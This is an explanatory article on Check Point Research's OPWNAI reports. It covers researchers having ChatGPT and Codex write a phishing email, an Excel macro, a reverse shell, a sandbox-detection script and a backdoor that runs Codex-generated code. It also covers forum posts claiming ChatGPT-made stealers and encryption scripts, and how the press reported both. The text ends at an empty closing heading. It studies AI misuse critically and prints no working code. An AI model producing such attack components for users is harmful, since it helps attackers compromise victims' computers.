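# Check Point Research's OPWNAI reports on malware written with ChatGPT, December 2022 to January 2023

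## What did Check Point have ChatGPT and Codex make in December 2022?

OPWNAI is Check Point Research's name for its reports on malware and the language models of the American company OpenAI. The name combines "OpenAI" with "pwn", hacker slang for taking control of a system. Check Point Research (CPR) is the threat-research arm of Check Point Software, an Israeli company that sells businesses security products such as firewalls and email protection. In December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, CPR published an experiment in which two OpenAI models wrote the parts of a simple cyberattack. In January 2023, it published a report on criminal forum users who said they were already using ChatGPT for similar purposes.

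OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The company made it by further training a GPT-3.5 series model on sample conversations and people's rankings of the model's answers (OpenAI, 2022). Users could reply to an answer and get a revised one, which proved important for CPR's purposes.

OpenAI had also tried to train the model to refuse inappropriate requests, but conceded at the launch that it would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". A separate classifier, the Moderation API, checked text to "warn or block", and OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. *New and improved content moderation tooling*, OpenAI's August 2022 announcement of the classifier, listed sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, but not malware or phishing. When the system only warned, the user could still read the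 text alongside a notice that it might violate OpenAI's policy.

Codex was older than ChatGPT and had a narrower purpose. OpenAI (2021) described it as a descendant of GPT-3 that turned plain-language requests into computer code, with training data that included billions of lines of public source code. It worked best in the programming language Python. Outside developers used it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI deprecated the Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a separate product, a coding agent.

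Others had tried such models on malicious code before CPR. In ChatGPT's first week, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer security researcher at New York University, asked it to find the flaw in a short program and write code that exploits it, an exercise like those he sets students early in a course. According to CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*, from 6 December 2022, the chatbot identified the flaw and wrote an attack that failed only because it had the number of characters wrong. It got the answer right when Dolan-Gavitt asked it to look again. In the same month, McKee and Noever (2022), in *Chatbots in a Botnet World*, tested ChatGPT on thirteen security-related coding tasks "with varying success".

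More than a year earlier, OpenAI's own researchers had reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write components for larger ones. It had no trouble with code that encrypts every file in a folder, but struggled with the text that attackers type into a website to make its database run their commands. The researchers concluded, as quoted by CyberScoop, that Codex's abilities at the time "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". It was therefore already known that these models could write components, and CPR set out to show that the components could be combined into a whole attack.

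### The infection flow

In *OpwnAI*, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) chose a familiar infection flow, meaning the chain of steps from the first message to the attacker's control of the victim's computer. It starts with a phishing email, which poses as a message from a trusted sender to make the reader open a file, follow a link or give up a password. Here the file is an Excel workbook containing a macro, a small program stored inside an Office document. The macro downloads a reverse shell, a program that makes the infected computer connect out to the attacker and accept commands. It connects outward because firewalls tend to restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones.

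The researchers set themselves one rule for this chain: "We did not write a single line of code". They say they put the pieces together and carried out the attack.

ChatGPT wrote the phishing email, because Codex could produce only code. The researchers asked for a message from a hosting company, which a contemporary news account preserved in the AI Incident Database identifies as the fictional Host4u. ChatGPT produced the email, along with a notice that the content might violate OpenAI's policy. Phishing often needs a fake web page, which somebody has to build and host. To avoid that, the researchers had ChatGPT change the email to ask the reader to download an Excel document instead. They called the new version excellent, but they do not report trying it on anyone.

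ChatGPT also wrote the macro over several rounds, in VBA, the programming language built into Office. Ben-Moshe and colleagues call the first version "very naive" and a later one better, though still very basic, but they don't explain what had improved. They stopped there, reasoning that one can keep refining and disguising such code indefinitely.

Everything else in the chain came from Codex, along with some extras:

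- The reverse shell, with a placeholder where the attacker's address would go.
- A script that checks whether a website is open to SQL injection, the trick of slipping database commands into a site's input.
- A port scanner, which finds out which network services a computer is running.
- A script that tries to detect a sandbox, the isolated environment in which defenders run suspicious programs to watch what they do. Malware that recognises a sandbox can keep quiet while it is in one. The researchers called this version basic and said that it would need more checks.
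- The conversion of the Python code into an ordinary Windows program, since the victim's computer might lack the software that Python scripts need in order to run.

Ben-Moshe and colleagues showed only the simplest form of each technique to avoid handing out too much malicious code. When they sum up the finished chain, they mention the email, the workbook with its macro, and the reverse shell, but not the scanners or the sandbox check. Those would help an attacker explore a network or avoid detection, but the chain does not depend on them. The researchers say that an AI can bundle all the scripts into one program, but they do not show one doing so. OpenAI's researchers had found something similar in 2021, when the model produced components and a person had to join them.

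### The program that asked Codex for code

Intrusions rarely go to plan, and an attacker may need a tool that nobody prepared. To show how a model might help, CPR built a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. Once on the victim's machine, the backdoor starts a reverse shell and waits for the attacker's instructions in plain English. It sends each instruction to Codex through the API, gets Python code back and runs it immediately.

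The researchers are less clear about who wrote the backdoor than about who wrote the infection flow. Their rule against writing a line of code themselves applied to the infection flow. They introduce the backdoor with "we created the following short Python code", and their introduction also says researchers created it. They say earlier that Codex wrote all the code "in what follows", which might include the backdoor, but the more natural reading is that people wrote this short program and Codex wrote the code it ran.

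The backdoor also lacks the human review that had made the macro usable. A person read the first version of the macro, found it inadequate and asked for another, whereas the backdoor runs whatever it receives. Stephen Tong, founder of the security firm Zellic, told CyberScoop that ChatGPT was good at producing things that were "95% correct", but a program that is 5% wrong often does nothing. If Codex was similar, many of the attacker's requests would have failed. CPR shows a few examples of the backdoor working but gives no success rate. The backdoor also depended on an OpenAI account, which OpenAI could close, and on one of the Codex models, which OpenAI deprecated about three months after the report came out. CPR returned to the idea in *AI in the Middle* (2026), which discusses malware that consults an AI service to decide its next step.

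CPR's later summaries blurred which parts of the work ChatGPT, Codex and people had each done. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), the report on the criminal forums, credits ChatGPT alone with the whole infection flow, including a reverse shell "capable of accepting commands in English". But Codex wrote the reverse shell, and the English commands were a feature of the backdoor, which also relied on Codex. The blurb for a CPR podcast ten days later, Check Point Research's *AI Can Write Malware Now. Are We Doomed?* (2023), describes AI in general as able to write "an entire attack chain" and doesn't mention the people who designed and assembled this one.

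The December report also has a short section for defenders, with two small Python functions that the researchers had Codex write. One helps to search files for web addresses using YARA, a tool for matching patterns in suspicious files. The other uses a file's digital fingerprint to look up how many antivirus products flag the file on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many such products. Ben-Moshe and colleagues admit that better versions of both were already available for free, and offer theirs to encourage experimentation. They don't compare the attack scripts with existing tools, though that would have been at least as useful to the reader.

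### Who did the hard work?

After completing the chain, the researchers write that "the hard work was done by the AIs." That is fair if the hard work means writing the code, but their account shows that they made many decisions themselves. They chose a macro to deliver a reverse shell, and put it in a workbook so they wouldn't need a fake website. They recognized that the first macro was naive, and they knew that a Python script might not run on the victim's computer and how to deal with that. Someone without that background might well have stopped at the first macro and never found out what was wrong with it.

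CyberScoop's *Reality check*, an article from early 2023, argued that the many security-company reports published after ChatGPT's release tended to obscure how much experts contributed by steering the model and correcting its code. Its examples from CPR's experiment were the sandbox check and the test for SQL injection, which only an expert programmer would think to request. The conversion to a Windows program is a better example, because the chain works without either of those checks, but without the conversion the reverse shell would have been useless on many machines. Marcus Hutchins, a former malware developer who had run his own tests, told CyberScoop that people who understand software development fail to notice how much they are adding.

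Sergey Shykevich, who managed Check Point's threat intelligence group, largely conceded the point in the same article. "The attacker has to know what exactly he wants," he said, and has to be able to specify what the program should do; simply asking for malware would produce little of use. In December, however, Tech Monitor had quoted him as saying that anyone with "minimal resources and zero knowledge in code" could easily exploit ChatGPT. The two statements are compatible if "zero knowledge in code" is read literally, as describing people who cannot program but know how an attack works. I doubt many readers took it that way, given the word "anyone".

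CPR's experiment supports the claim that people who already understand an attack could get working parts for it without writing the code themselves. It doesn't show whether beginners could do the same, because CPR gave the task to three of its own researchers rather than to people with no security training. ChatGPT might supply some of the knowledge that beginners lack. Jamie Moles, a senior technical manager at the security company ExtraHop, told Tech Monitor that he had got ChatGPT to explain how to use a ready-made hacking tool, and he worried about what it could teach beginners. But beginners would struggle to notice its mistakes. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of the launch because so many of them looked right but were wrong.

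### Would the attack have worked?

Ben-Moshe and colleagues do not say how many requests each part took or how many answers they threw away. Nor do they say whether the same requests would produce usable code again, though OpenAI had warned that small changes in wording could change ChatGPT's answers. They report no antivirus results for the macro or the Windows program, even though one of their defensive scripts looks up such results. They do not describe testing the attack on a computer with ordinary protection. It is also unclear whether they ran the whole chain. Near the start they write that they executed the attack, but at the end of the walk-through they write that executing it is all that remains.

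Check Point concedes in its conclusion that the code and the infection flow "can be defended against using simple procedures", but does not name them. One such procedure was already being rolled out to Office users by default.

Windows marks files that come from the internet, including email attachments. Excel used to open marked workbooks with macros disabled but show a button to enable them, so an attacker only had to persuade the victim to click it. In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for these files and blocked their macros. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the change began to reach the Current Channel, one of Office's update schedules, on 27 July 2022, and reached the Monthly Enterprise Channel on 11 October. In December, an up-to-date Windows computer on either schedule would normally have blocked the macro in CPR's workbook. The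 recipient could still have unblocked it in the file's properties, unless their employer's settings prevented this, but the attacker would have had to persuade them to do much more than click a button.

Organisations on the slower Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel did not get the default macro block until 10 January 2023, three weeks after CPR published. Their administrators could have set an equivalent policy earlier, as Microsoft recommended, but where they had not, one click might still have been enough to run the macro. Ben-Moshe and colleagues do not mention any of this. The block applies equally to macros written by ChatGPT and by people, so using ChatGPT to write the code did not help the attack get past it.

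## What did Check Point find on criminal forums in January 2023?

On 6 January 2023, Check Point Research (CPR) reported on what criminals said they were doing with OpenAI's models, having earlier covered what its own researchers could do with them. CPR had looked through several major underground forums, where criminals trade stolen data, tools and advice, and it described three threads from the last eleven days of December 2022. It named only one of the posters and did not name the forum. Later that month, another security company, Recorded Future, published *I, Chatbot* (2023), which names the other two posters and places all three on one English-language site, BreachForums.

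### Three threads from December

CPR's first case was a thread of 29 December called "ChatGPT – Benefits of Malware". Its author, who went by 0x27, wrote that he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware described in security researchers' publications. As an example he shared an infostealer, which is malware that collects files or passwords and sends them to the attacker. CPR analysed the Python code and confirmed that it was a basic stealer. It searches the computer for 12 common file types, including Office documents, PDFs and images, copies the files to a temporary folder, compresses the copies and uploads them to a server. 0x27 did not encrypt the upload, so other people might also obtain the stolen files.

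He also posted a short Java program that downloads PuTTY and runs it hidden from the user. PuTTY is a legitimate, widely used tool for logging in to other computers, so the program as posted downloaded nothing harmful. CPR was concerned that someone could change it to download malware instead. CPR doesn't say how either program would get onto a victim's computer, whereas the December experiment used the phishing email and the macro for this.

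On 21 December, eight days before 0x27's thread, a forum member called USDoD posted a Python script for encrypting files and stressed that it was the first script he had ever written. Another member said the code looked like OpenAI's. USDoD confirmed that OpenAI had given him a "nice [helping] hand to finish the script". Recorded Future takes this to mean ChatGPT, which is probably right, but USDoD mentions only OpenAI in the words CPR quotes, and OpenAI's Codex could also write Python.

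CPR called the script a hodgepodge. One part creates a cryptographic key for signing files. Another encrypts a list of files or everything in a folder, using two encryption methods together and a password written into the script. Other functions help detect whether anyone has altered a file, and each encryption function has a matching decryption function. CPR acknowledged that all of this could belong to an ordinary privacy tool, but thought that someone could easily modify the script to encrypt a whole computer without the user doing anything. That would make it ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

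CPR warned that the script could become ransomware if somebody first fixed its "script and syntax problems". A syntax error normally stops a Python program from running, so USDoD's script may not have worked as he posted it. CPR does not say whether it tried running the script. The hard-coded password would also have weakened it as ransomware, because anyone with a copy of the script could read the password and unlock the files.

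The third thread, titled "Abusing ChatGPT to create Dark Web Marketplaces scripts", dates from New Year's Eve. Recorded Future describes what appears to be the same thread and names its author as Pain. CPR writes that he showed how easy it is to create a dark-web marketplace, a site where people trade stolen accounts, payment cards, malware or drugs for cryptocurrency. But the code he published only fetched the current prices of Bitcoin, Monero and Ethereum from an outside service for use in a market's payment system, a function that a legal shop accepting cryptocurrency also needs. CPR describes no code for listing goods, managing accounts or holding buyers' money, all of which a working market would need. Unlike in the other two cases, it does not report having analysed what Pain posted. BreachForums had banned him by late January.

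### What CPR could check

CPR writes that its analysis of the infostealer "confirms the cybercriminal's claims". The analysis confirms that the script steals files but can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote it, because a person could have written the same code, copied it from a public repository, or repaired a faulty answer from the chatbot until it worked. CPR's evidence of authorship consisted of the posters' claims and screenshots from their threads, one of which it captions as "proof". CPR does not report recreating the scripts with ChatGPT or asking OpenAI to look for matching conversations.

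The claims are still plausible. Recorded Future's analysts, who had little experience with ChatGPT, could get it to reproduce malicious code like the code they had seen on the forums, so it could probably have written these scripts. USDoD's statement is also somewhat more believable than the other two, because he was replying to someone else's suspicion and admitting that he had help made his first script less impressive. 0x27 and Pain had started their threads specifically to show that ChatGPT could do this.

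However, ChatGPT's name had become a selling point. Recorded Future found forum members passing off simple, freely available scripts as ChatGPT malware, in some cases to sell them to script kiddies, would-be hackers who can't tell useful code from useless code. One member of XSS, a Russian-language forum, shared an infostealer that he said ChatGPT had written in Python, but it appeared to be in PowerShell. CPR doesn't describe any of its three posters as selling the code, so they had less reason to lie. OpenAI's models probably contributed to their scripts, but nobody outside the conversations knows how much.

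CPR names no victims of the scripts and reports no attacks that used them. It claimed that criminals had begun "using OpenAI to develop malicious tools", which is reasonable for the first two cases as long as "develop" isn't taken to imply that the tools were used. CPR thought it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite tool on the dark web. Check Point's Sergey Shykevich told SC Media that he had not expected to see malicious tools on the forums within two to three weeks.

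### Were the posters beginners?

The cases don't show that many criminals using OpenAI's models "have no development skills at all", though CPR writes in its introduction that some of them "clearly showed" this.

0x27 could clearly program, or at least work with other people's programs. He had previously shared scripts that automate what an attacker does after breaking in, a C++ program for phishing passwords, and cracked copies of SpyNote, malware that gives an attacker remote control of an Android phone. CPR called him "tech-oriented" and believed he was posting to teach less capable criminals. Some of his readers may well have been beginners, but CPR gives no example of one who used his code. It doesn't discuss Pain's abilities.

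CPR judged that the remaining user, USDoD, was not a developer and had limited technical skills. But he said that OpenAI had helped him "finish" the script, which suggests that he had started it some other way. One person out of three is weak evidence for "many", and CPR doesn't say how many threads it read or how it chose these. If Recorded Future's identifications are right, all of CPR's detailed cases also came from one forum, although it had searched several.

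Shykevich made a more defensible version of the argument to TechTarget. He said he had seen nothing "really sophisticated" come out of ChatGPT, and that it mostly allowed more people to join the criminals who develop tools. USDoD is an example, if his script really was his first, as he claimed.

### Art, e-books and access from Russia

The rest of the January report covers schemes that involved no malware. At the start of 2023, several people started threads on other forums about making money with OpenAI's products. Most proposed generating pictures with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model, and selling them on legitimate sites such as Etsy. One explained how to use ChatGPT to write an e-book or a short chapter and sell it. CPR classifies these schemes as fraud but doesn't say who would be defrauded. Selling a computer-generated picture is not a crime in itself, though it could be fraud if the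 seller lied about where it came from.

Recorded Future found more clearly deceptive schemes. Forum members claimed to be selling ChatGPT-written e-books under false pen names and passing off ChatGPT's work as their own on freelancing sites. Some boasted of earning more than $4,000 a day. Recorded Future thought this was possible, but that they were probably exaggerating to attract visitors to their profiles.

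Check Point Research published *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI’s Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT*, a short note based on three screenshots, a week after the report on the three threads. The restrictions in the title were the checks that kept people in Russia from opening or paying for an account, not ChatGPT's refusals to write harmful content. The screenshots showed people asking how to get round those checks or explaining how to do it. Recorded Future saw similar requests on BreachForums and XSS.

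This is decent evidence that forum users in Russia wanted access to ChatGPT, but CPR's evidence of why they wanted it is much weaker. CPR believes they were "most likely" trying to test ChatGPT in their daily criminal work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Try to Bypass ChatGPT's Restrictions For Malicious Purposes*, Shykevich gave as the reason that ChatGPT could make a hacker "more cost-efficient". That may be right, given where some of them were asking. But millions of law-abiding people were also curious about ChatGPT that month, and anyone in Russia who wanted to try it faced the same checks.

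### What did ChatGPT add to USDoD's career?

Of the three posters, only USDoD left enough of a public record to compare his use of an AI model with his other activities. His technical skills were limited, but CPR describes him as a reputable member of the underground who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies. He had become notorious that same month after offering for sale, on 10 December 2022, the contact details of more than 80,000 members of InfraGard, a programme in which the FBI exchanges threat information with people who run power, water, financial and other essential services.

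USDoD told the journalist Brian Krebs how he had obtained the data of InfraGard members, as KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported three days later. In November he had applied to join InfraGard in the name of the chief executive of a large American financial company, giving the executive's real mobile number but an email address of his own. To his surprise, the FBI approved the application in early December. The executive told Krebs that the FBI had never made contact to check it. USDoD then found that any program could request members' data through the website's API, and he asked a friend to write a Python script to collect it. He was asking $50,000 for the data but did not expect to get that much.

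Eleven days after putting the database up for sale, USDoD posted what he called his first script, also in Python. ChatGPT could probably have done the friend's job in 2022, since it took only a short program that requests records from a website and saves them. Not having to find a willing programmer would save an attacker time and reduce the number of people who know about the crime. But USDoD already had a willing programmer, and he had talked his way in before he needed one. This makes his case weak evidence of uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with an AI model beyond what search engines, public code or hired help already allowed.

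His later break-ins followed much the same pattern. In *I'm Not Pro-Russia and I'm Not a Terrorist!*, Dissent (2023) asked him how much he relied on social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access. He answered "100%" and named impersonation as his favourite technique. That month he had leaked data on 3,200 suppliers of the aircraft maker Airbus, which he got using the login of an employee at a Turkish airline. He had found the login in infostealer logs, the collections of stolen credentials that circulate on criminal forums. He therefore relied on infostealers, but ones that other people had already written and spread. 0x27's script would have been a poor substitute, because by CPR's description it gathered documents and images and did not look for saved passwords.

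USDoD's own account calls for some caution because CrowdStrike (2024), a security company, found that he had exaggerated earlier claims, probably to improve his reputation. It did agree that he had worked mainly by social engineering since at least 2020. CrowdStrike had a stake in the matter, since he had just announced that he had leaked its list of hacking groups.

He is also linked to one of the largest data thefts of 2024. In April he advertised data from National Public Data, a Florida background-check company, for $3.5 million. Dissent (2024), in *NationalPublicData.com Hack Exposes a Nation’s Data*, quoted Krebs's correction of the common mistake that the 2.9 billion records in the advertisement were people rather than rows of data. According to KrebsOnSecurity, someone leaked the data in July, and it covered more than 272 million people, many of them dead. Krebs also found that a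 sister site had left a file of usernames and passwords open to the public. He did not establish that the thief had used it, and the company's founder told him that the passwords no longer worked. USDoD admitted to Krebs that he had stolen the data but denied leaking or selling it, which is hard to reconcile with his April advertisement.

In October 2024, Brazil's Federal Police arrested a man in Belo Horizonte who, they said, had boasted of the InfraGard leak. They did not name him, but in August someone claiming to be USDoD had told a news site that he was a 33-year-old from the same state. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) also gives the arrested man's age as 33. USDoD had told Dissent that he started hacking in 1999, aged 11, but a man of 33 would have been about eight that year. The Record's *Hacker allegedly behind attacks on FBI, Airbus, National Public Data arrested* quotes the police as saying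 that the warrant covered two sales of the force's own data, in May 2020 and February 2022, both before ChatGPT existed.

None of these accounts of his break-ins mentions ChatGPT. The best hint that his programming had improved comes from August 2024. Four days after telling Krebs that he planned to retire, he was back on BreachForums with code for attacking websites that used a popular WordPress theme. He claimed to have written it himself. He may have learned to program by then, with or without an AI model's help, or he may have been exaggerating again.

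ChatGPT might have been more useful to him for writing English, which was not his first language. He had hoped to use the InfraGard account to message other executives while posing as the chief executive, and he gave Krebs a screenshot of what he said was one such message. Readers of KrebsOnSecurity mocked the writing in the comments, and one asked whether its author really thought that anyone who wrote like that could run a large company. ChatGPT had been available for about two weeks and could have fixed the grammar in seconds, but there is no evidence that he used it for this.

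## How did the press report the findings, and how accurately?

Most articles about CPR's two reports got the main facts right, and a few explained the limits of the code better than CPR had. Many of the mistakes were in headlines or in articles that relied on other articles, but some came from Check Point's own publicity.

The coverage began in the trade press. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, has an entry titled *ChatGPT Abused to Develop Malicious Softwares* that lists articles about the December experiment from SDxCentral, TechRadar and the Indian newspaper Mint. TechRadar's headline was "ChatGPT is being used to create malicious emails and code", though the only users CPR had described were its own researchers. Axios' *Hackers could get help from the new AI chatbot* (2023), published on 3 January, was more careful, noting that an attacker would still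 need a basic knowledge of coding and of how attacks work to see which of ChatGPT's answers needed fixing.

The January report got much more attention than the December one, probably because it was about actual criminals. Forbes and Ars Technica covered it on 6 January, the day CPR published it. General outlets such as The Hindu and Fox Business also covered it, as did sites in Spanish, Italian, German and Dutch. By 15 February the story had reached the Catalan government's security blog, Notes de Seguretat. *Hackers are already using ChatGPT to introduce new malware* (2023) relayed Axios's summary of CPR's account of the forum posts.

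### What Incident 443 counts

The AI Incident Database lists 25 reports of the story under Incident 443, but fewer than 25 are independent accounts of CPR's findings. One is CPR's own January post. A ZDNet article appears twice, and the entry from ZDNet's German site seems to be another version of it. CyberScoop's article of 6 December came out before CPR had published any of its findings. Some later entries are about other people's experiments. Fox News' *AI-created malware sends shockwaves through cybersecurity world* (2023), for example, covers malware that Aaron Mulgrew, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, said he had made with ChatGPT. A second Forbes story is about GPT-4, a newer model, and a CNET article opens with ChatGPT refusing to write a phishing email.

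Judging by their titles and opening lines, about 15 of the 25 items on the list are mainly about CPR's reports. The list also omits a lot of coverage, including the articles in Axios, Dark Reading and SC Media, so it is a poor measure of how widely the story spread.

The entry also alleges that OpenAI's system "harmed internet users", but CPR identified no victims. The editors date the incident to 21 December 2022, which is only the day USDoD posted his encryption script.

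In a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, *ChatGPT Misused for Malware Creation and Subscription Scams* (2022) combines CPR's December experiment with unrelated apps that used ChatGPT's name to trap people in expensive subscriptions. The entry's AI-generated explanation classes the combination as an incident because subscribers lost money, although nobody lost money in CPR's experiment.

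### Errors and where they came from

The headline of Ars Technica's *ChatGPT is enabling script kiddies to write functional malware* (2023) combines descriptions of two different people. According to CPR's analysis, 0x27's infostealer was functional malware, but he was not a script kiddie. USDoD was closer to one, but CPR said his script could become ransomware only "if the script and syntax problems are fixed". Ars Technica quotes this caveat further down in the article.

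The article also has some smaller errors. It puts two months between CPR's reports, but the gap was 18 days. It says that forum users were writing emails as well as software, but the only phishing email CPR had described was one its own researchers made. It also says the researchers had "no trouble" rewording their requests to get round OpenAI's restrictions, but Ben-Moshe and colleagues describe only a notice that ChatGPT displayed while still answering.

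Other writers took their account from Ars Technica. Das (2023), writing for the Indian site Firstpost, repeated part of it almost word for word. Bruce Schneier quoted it at length in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, and added that "we are seeing ChatGPT-written malware in the wild". Security researchers normally use "in the wild" for malware that is attacking real targets, but CPR had found code on a forum. TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Hackers hanno capito come usare ChatGPT per poter creare campagne malware* reported outright that criminals had begun using ChatGPT to carry out attacks.

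Forbes' *Armed With ChatGPT, Cybercriminals Build Malware And Plot Fake Girl Bots* (2023) correctly reported that a hacker "who'd previously shared Android malware" had shown off ChatGPT code that stole files, compressed them and sent them across the web. The Android malware was SpyNote, not 0x27's infostealer, but the sentence is easy to misread. PCMag's *Cybercriminals Using ChatGPT to Build Hacking Tools, Write Code* (2023), citing Forbes, wrongly reported that ChatGPT had written the Android malware and that the hacker had compressed it and shared it across the web.

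Hackread's *Cybercriminals Exploiting OpenAI’s ChatGPT to Deploy Malware* also says ChatGPT wrote the Android malware. In its opening, the article credits Check Point with discovering that scammers were building chatbots to pose as girls, but Forbes had heard this from Alex Holden, founder of another company, Hold Security. Hackread called the criminals' tools "powerful", though CPR had called them "pretty basic".

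Forbes made one error of its own, which PCMag and Hackread repeated. It said 0x27's second program "installed a backdoor on a computer", but the program only downloaded and ran PuTTY, which doesn't let outsiders into the computer. Forbes may have been thinking of CPR's warning that someone could adapt the program to fetch malware.

Check Point's press release, which survives in Global Security Mag's *Examples of ChatGPT being used to Develop Malicious Tools* (2023), was less careful than the report it advertised. It says that a criminal showed how to create scripts for a dark-web marketplace, but omits that the code he published only fetched cryptocurrency prices. It also suggests that people with almost no programming skill could use ChatGPT to become "fully-fledged" cybercriminals, but none of the three cases showed anyone doing this. TechRadar's *Hackers are using ChatGPT to write malware*,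 which uses the release's quotation from Sergey Shykevich, makes the same omission about the marketplace code. It also refers to "dangerous malware and ransomware", though CPR had found no working ransomware.

Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Already Exploiting ChatGPT to Write Malicious Code* mentioned the price-fetching code but still called the marketplace "entirely automated". According to its subheading, ChatGPT helps people with "absolutely no coding experience" develop malware. This wasn't simply a journalist's exaggeration, because Shykevich had told Dark Reading that an attacker needed no such experience. The title of Maruccia's TechSpot article, *ChatGPT is also getting used to write fairly complex malicious code*, is harder to justify, because the article lists the same basic tools as the other coverage.

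Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) rightly called the tools basic, but said that USDoD's script needed only "a few minor problems" fixed to become ransomware. CPR never called the problems minor, so the added word changed the meaning, but the reading is understandable because CPR had said that someone could "easily" modify the script. Notes de Seguretat then repeated the word "minor".

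Some of the coverage in other languages closely copied Check Point's text and added no evidence of its own. B2B Cyber Security's *OpenAI*, on a German trade site, repeated CPR's claim that many of the criminals had no development skills at all. Security Management's *Check Point ziet eerste voorbeelden van door ChatGPT ontwikkelde schadelijke tools* printed Shykevich's quotation from the press release in Dutch, but attributed it to Zahier Madhar, a security engineer at Check Point.

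### What journalists added

Forbes got an outside opinion from Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout. He doubted that ChatGPT could yet write anything as complex as Conti, the ransomware that criminals had used against Ireland's health service, but he expected it to help beginners make simpler malware that would be about as effective.

ZDNet's *People are already trying to get ChatGPT to write malware* (2023), which Hi-Network reposted, quoted the caveat about syntax and had Shykevich expand on it. He said the script needed improvements but could do much the same as ransomware once it worked. He also said it was "extremely difficult" to know whether ChatGPT had written a particular piece of malware. This admission matters because Check Point's report said its analysis had confirmed 0x27's claims. The Register's *Cybercrooks are telling ChatGPT to create malicious code* (2023) noted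 that ChatGPT was notorious for buggy code.

SC Media's *Cybercriminals are already using ChatGPT to own you* reported that the marketplace thread was for "skids", or script kiddies, who didn't want to learn languages such as Python. CPR had left out this detail, which makes the thread better evidence that someone was trying to recruit beginners, but doesn't show that any beginner succeeded. The same article called USDoD's script "functional" without mentioning its syntax problems.

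The best headline was the Washington Post's *Yes, ChatGPT can write malicious code* (2023), which continued "but not well" and appeared almost three weeks after CPR's report. The article described the effect on malware as real but limited, and stressed that much depended on who was using ChatGPT. It was mainly about Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot*, so it had more evidence to draw on than the articles written on 6 January.

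### Were the forum posts circular evidence?

In MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*, Marcus Hutchins described the use of criminals' posts about ChatGPT as evidence as circular reporting. He wrote that security companies had spent months promoting ChatGPT as a hacking tool, so criminals were naturally posting about it, and people then sent him links to the posts as proof that the companies had been right. He gave the example that if he claimed to have hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans, people would go looking for it, and he could cite their forum posts as evidence that the money existed.

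The comparison doesn't fit CPR's cases very well. There is no money in the beans, but 0x27 posted a program that CPR found did what he said. Recorded Future had also reproduced such code with ChatGPT. USDoD was hardly exploiting the hype, since he mentioned OpenAI only when another member brought it up.

The timing supports Hutchins better. All three threads appeared after CPR's first report, and USDoD's came only two days later. CPR doesn't say whether any of the posters had read it. But they could easily have heard about ChatGPT elsewhere. It was already famous, and Ben-Moshe and colleagues had noted that Twitter was full of examples of malicious code it had written. Ordinary curiosity explains the December threads at least as well as security marketing does.

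Recorded Future found that 0x27 and USDoD were using the articles by CPR, Forbes and Ars Technica to raise their standing on BreachForums, and it printed a post in which 0x27 acknowledged the coverage. CPR had not named 0x27, but it had given the title of his thread, so other members could easily identify him. Recorded Future thought the articles might have made the posters look more legitimate, and that media attention motivates some criminals more than money does, but it also published their usernames and screenshots of their posts.

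The three threads CPR found were posted in December, before the January articles, so the coverage can't have prompted them. Posts from after 6 January deserve less trust, because by then other forum members could see from the articles that claiming to have made malware with ChatGPT could get them into the news.

Hutchins also wrote that every example he had seen fit one of three groups: people selling access to ChatGPT, programmers showing off, and non-programmers asking why their code didn't work. He doesn't say how many he had seen. 0x27 fits the second group. USDoD is close to the third, though CPR doesn't describe him as asking for help. Hutchins had not come across a beginner with working malware, and CPR's report doesn't contain one either. The lack of such a case is a stronger objection than circularity, because it would hold even if no criminal had read a security company's blog.

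### Check Point's interests and OpenAI's response

Check Point had an obvious commercial interest in the story. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, commenting on Schneier's blog, thought the January report looked like "a PR attempt", and the title of Check Point Research's podcast, which included "Are We Doomed?", fit that impression. But the report itself contained most of the caveats needed to correct the coverage. The press release omitted the report's caveat that it was too early to tell how far criminals would adopt ChatGPT.

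Shykevich used the attention to call for controls on AI companies. He told Forbes that protection would "unfortunately" have to come through regulation, and that the law might have to compel companies like OpenAI to train their models to detect abuse. His suggestion to Dark Reading was identity checks like those used by online banks and payment services. He told SC Media that OpenAI could block users who repeatedly tried to bypass its controls, or add a digital signature that would let investigators trace malware to a user. These measures would not obviously increase sales of Check Point's products. A signature would help prove authorship, which he had described to ZDNet as a problem, but a criminal could probably remove it from a short script by rewriting the code.

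OpenAI said very little in public. Forbes, PCMag, Hackread and ZDNet reported that it had not responded to the January findings. On 3 January, before CPR published them, a spokesperson had told Axios that ChatGPT was a research preview and that OpenAI was constantly looking for ways to prevent abuse. Axios repeated this statement a week later and identified it as an earlier one. Notes de Seguretat, however, wrote that OpenAI had warned of such abuse "on several occasions".

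Shykevich told SC Media that OpenAI added new controls an hour after CPR's post appeared. The article doesn't say what the controls were or how he knew that the post had prompted them. An hour is very little time to design and release a change, so OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman later told an audience at the SXSW festival that the company's models could be useful for cyberattacks now that they were getting better at writing code, according to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Gut Check*. ITPro's *OpenAI says hackers keep trying to use its services for cyber attacks* reports that OpenAI went on to disrupt more than 20 attempts to misuse its models in less than a year. Some of the users had been debugging malware with ChatGPT, but OpenAI said attempts to build malware appeared to have largely failed.

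## How far did ChatGPT's code help attackers?

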